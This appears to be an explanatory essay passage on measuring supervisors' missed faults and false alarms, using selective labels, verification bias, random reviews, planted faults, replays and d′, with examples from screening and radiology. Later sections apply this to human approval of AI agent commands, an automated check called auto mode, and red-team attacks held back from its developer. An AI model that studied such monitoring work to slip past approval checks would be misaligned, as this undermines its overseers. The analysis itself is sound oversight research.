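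Stopping an action also hides what it would have led to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody learns whether they would have turned up if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affected 1,429 of the 2,497 cardiac arrest patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Doctors had withdrawn or limited these patients' life support, or another event such as organ failure had intervened, so nobody could observe whether they would have recovered. Counting all those deaths as proof that the patients could not have recovered would make every decision to stop treatment look correct.

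When people check outcomes, they mostly check the suspicious cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most people with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100 | 400 |
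| People who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found by biopsy | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But one in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, and if that rate holds for all 400 people with a normal scan, the scan missed 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%. The false-alarm rate among people who had a biopsy is too high, at 42% instead of 9%. This problem is called verification bias, and an organisation that looks closely only at its supervisors' interventions will have it too.

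Checking the two groups in different ways can also cause bias, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* points out. An organisation would risk this if it simulated the outcome of every intervention but relied on customer complaints to find missed faults.

### Reviewing a random sample of cases left alone

The most direct remedy is to thoroughly inspect a random sample of the actions the supervisor let through. US border officers do this in a programme called COMPEX, described in *Land Ports of Entry*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A computer randomly picks vehicles that officers have already cleared, and officers search them for anything the normal inspection missed. To estimate the total number of major violations, the border agency multiplies the violation rate in these searches by the number of travellers who were not sent for a second inspection,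 then adds the violations caught in normal inspections. The share intercepted is the number caught in normal inspections divided by this total.

The sample has to be random. If the 40 people with normal scans had biopsies because cancer ran in their families, their cancer rate would overstate the rate among the other 360. The checks also have to be thorough. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that inspectors did not always follow the sampling rules or search carefully enough, so the statistics may have been unreliable.

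Even a well-run review is imprecise when missed faults are rare. The supervisor in the 10,000-action example lets about 9,040 actions through, including 26 faults. A random review of 1,000 of those actions would find about three faults. Each stands for about nine in the full set, which gives an estimate of 27 missed faults, or 27% of all faults. But finding three is consistent with a true miss rate from about 7% to 52%.

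Cronin and Vickers show how much an estimated catch rate can depend on a single case. In their example, finding two cancers instead of one among the 40 biopsies lowers the estimate from 87% to 77%. They also discuss a published study that reported a 100% catch rate for a cervical cancer test after correcting for verification bias. One missed cancer among the women checked would have reduced it to 70%. The border agency decided against using COMPEX for commercial vehicles partly because violations are rarer among them, so it would have had to search a large number.

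An organisation can find more missed faults with the same number of reviews if supervisors rate how suspicious each action looked, because it can then review mostly actions just below the threshold. In the example, about four fifths of the missed faults lie within one standard deviation below the threshold, among less than a third of the actions left alone. A random 1,000 actions from this range would include seven or eight missed faults, compared with three in a random 1,000 of all the actions left alone. The organisation still has to review some of the less suspicious actions, and weight each fault by the number of actions it represents.

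### Planting known faults

If real missed faults are too rare to find, an organisation can plant its own. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted images in 2.9% of bags.

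A screener who catches 90 of 100 planted images probably has a true catch rate between 83% and 95%. If the screener catches 9 of 10, the range is about 60% to 98%. Two screeners who score 88 and 92 out of 100 may therefore be equally good.

Buser and colleagues found that when the average catch rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. At that number, the scores had a reliability of 70%, meaning that 70% of their variation reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 80%, and ideally over 90%, before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 90% reliability required 357 images per screener in the first half-year. In the last half-year, when most screeners caught nearly everything and their scores hardly differed, it required 728, more than any screener saw in six months.

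Planted faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. The airport ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real weapons or dummy threats through. Screeners who caught more planted images did better in these tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But screeners caught a smaller share of the threats in the covert tests, 79% on average, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images probably catches a smaller share of real threats. Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe once the system shows that there is no planted image.

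People may also learn to recognise the test. Catch rates at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. Keeping some tests secret helps to distinguish the two. When the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode, it gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another hidden. The strengthened check caught about half of the hidden attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

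Planting faults also makes them more common, which lowers the threshold the organisation is trying to measure. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. A hospital that tested its staff only in such a session would overestimate how many cancers they catch in practice.

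Even in normal work, the planting rate can affect the supervisor's threshold. Suppose an organisation plants faults in 2.9% of the actions in the 10,000-action example, and the supervisor adjusts fully to the higher fault rate. The threshold falls from 1.34 to 0.65, and the supervisor catches 91% of faults instead of 74%. Planting one fault per 1,000 actions would raise the catch rate only to 76%, but collecting 100 tests would take 100,000 actions. An organisation with many supervisors can pool their results to measure the group, though not each individual.

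A permanent programme avoids this measurement problem, since supervisors always work with planted faults. But it may leave them with the wrong threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the total cost from real faults and false alarms would be about 3,000 instead of 2,170. Permanent planting therefore makes most sense where supervisors would otherwise intervene too late.

The benefit may also be limited to the types of fault the organisation plants. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two rare letters. Planting extra letters raised the catch rate for the letter planted most often from 70.5% to 78.9%. The catch rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

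### Replaying interventions

Random reviews and planted faults show what supervisors miss. To find out how many interventions were false alarms, an organisation can simulate what would have happened without them, as Waymo does with its test drivers' takeovers.

The interventions made on the weakest evidence are the most useful for checking the threshold. The organisation can identify them by asking supervisors to record how sure they were each time they intervened. In the 10,000-action example, about 2% of these interventions should turn out to be justified. If the share is much higher, supervisors are waiting too long. If none of 300 such interventions was justified, that suggests supervisors are stepping in too readily.

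Engineers can often run an AI agent's refused command on a copy of the system to see what it does, but doctors can't do this with a patient. For the cardiac arrest patients whose outcome was unknowable, Shen and colleagues used estimates from three to five experts of how likely each patient would have been to recover with continued treatment. Such estimates are better than treating every death as inevitable, but the experts may share the assumptions of the doctors who stopped treatment. The study also found that prediction models with similar scores on patients with known outcomes could give quite different estimates for the rest, so a model or supervisor that does well on cases with known outcomes may still be wrong about the others.

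### Separating the threshold from sensitivity

Once an organisation has both error rates, it can calculate its supervisors' sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of normal actions stopped)

z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. The threshold is −z(share of normal actions stopped). The organisation can compare this threshold with the best one for that d′, calculated using the formula from the expected-cost rule.

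The table shows why it needs both rates. Two supervisors in the 10,000-action example each catch half of the faults, but for different reasons.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 50% | 50% |
| Normal actions stopped | 2.3% | 16% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2 | 1 |
| Current threshold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Best threshold | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Total cost now | 2,730 | 4,070 |
| Total cost with the best threshold | 2,170 | 4,040 |

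Supervisor A is good at telling faults from normal behaviour but waits too long to intervene, so lowering A's threshold saves 560. Moving supervisor B's threshold saves almost nothing, because B needs better evidence.

Airports usually can't do this calculation with planted images because they don't have the false alarm rate. The system in the study by Buser and colleagues recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were correct because the bag contained a forbidden bottle of liquid. Also planting complete images of harmless bags would provide the false alarm rate.

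Evans and colleagues did include normal mammograms. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of them in routine work and 27% in the test session. Combined with the hit rates, these give a d′ of about 1.4 and 1.8. So they may have searched better in the test session as well as using a lower threshold, although with so few cases the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

Comparing supervisors who see similar cases can also reveal differences in sensitivity. If they differed only in their thresholds, those who intervened more would miss fewer faults. Chan's *Selection with Skills* found the opposite among radiologists: those who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases among the patients they cleared. According to Stanford's SIEPR, a study of over 4 million potential pneumonia cases attributed nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases to skill. Microeconomic Insights' *The role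 of diagnostic skill* explains that less skilled radiologists diagnose more people because they consider a missed case worse than a needless treatment. Requiring all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate would make the less skilled ones miss even more cases.

Low sensitivity isn't always the supervisor's fault. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional airport screeners with a device that highlighted possible explosives. When it highlighted the wrong part of a bag that contained a knife, the screeners missed more knives. Telling them to be more suspicious may not help if the device has drawn their attention elsewhere. The study suggests giving clearer instructions or sending every flagged bag straight to a second inspection.

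### How well people judge permission prompts

The same formula gives a rough estimate of d′ for people who approve an AI agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and users in general refuse 3% of all permission prompts. Since z(13.6%) is −1.10 and z(3%) is −1.88, d′ is about 0.8.

At that sensitivity, users who caught 89% of dangerous commands, as auto mode did, would also refuse about two thirds of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold alone would therefore make the agent almost unusable. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous and missing it were 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, these users would do best to approve almost everything.

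The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. It also combines the 13.6% rate from paid testers with the 3% rate from ordinary users. Some of the refusals were presumably justified or had nothing to do with safety, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower. If it were 1%, d′ would be about 1.2, and catching 89% would still require refusing half of the harmless prompts.

The estimate also averages people who read the prompts with people who don't. Suppose four fifths of people approve every command without reading the prompt. The other fifth, who do read the prompts, would then be stopping 68% of dangerous commands and 15% of harmless ones, for a d′ of 1.5. In that case, getting more people to read the prompts would help more than asking the readers to be stricter.

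People can do better when the prompts are few and clear. In Yan's experiment with 18 plain-language prompts, d′ was about 1.8, with the hit rate and false-alarm rate coming from the same people. Auto mode's d′ is about 3.6, based on the real overeager actions and harmless actions in Anthropic's evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so we can't tell exactly how much better the automated check is.

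*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a game on a developer's blog, scalex.dev, in which players expected trouble and about 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed only a third of the threats, but they also often blocked harmless commands. For example, they blocked a command that deletes a project's build output 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

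### Choosing a remedy

Moving the threshold takes little effort, so it is worth trying first when the supervisor's sensitivity is good. If sensitivity is poor, the organisation needs to improve the evidence the supervisor sees or assign the check to a more sensitive person or system.

It can also reduce the harm from each false alarm, for example by slowing a machine instead of stopping it. In the 10,000-action example, halving that harm and adjusting the threshold to match would reduce the total harm from 2,170 to about 1,580. The supervisor would catch 84 faults instead of 74, with no improvement in sensitivity.

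| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many missed faults, few false alarms and a good d′ | The threshold is too high. | **Move the threshold** down. Tell supervisors which signs to act on, and remove any penalty for needless stops. |
| Few missed faults, many false alarms, and almost none of the weakest-evidence interventions justified | The threshold is too low. | **Move the threshold** up. Show supervisors the replays and the current fault rate. |
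| Many missed faults and many false alarms | Supervisors can't tell faults from normal behaviour. | **Improve the evidence** with clearer displays, more time or a separate source of information. |
| The threshold is right for the costs, but interventions take up too much time | Each false alarm does too much harm. | **Make false alarms cheaper** with a milder first response or a quicker safe restart. Then recalculate the threshold. |
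| Supervisors catch fewer planted faults as a session goes on, and refuse fewer harmless actions too | They may have stopped looking. | **Improve the evidence** by asking about fewer, clearer cases and adding breaks. |
| d′ stays low despite better evidence, and an automated check has lower total costs on the same cases | The task doesn't suit a human supervisor. | **Replace the human check**, and keep people for decisions that depend on what only they know. |
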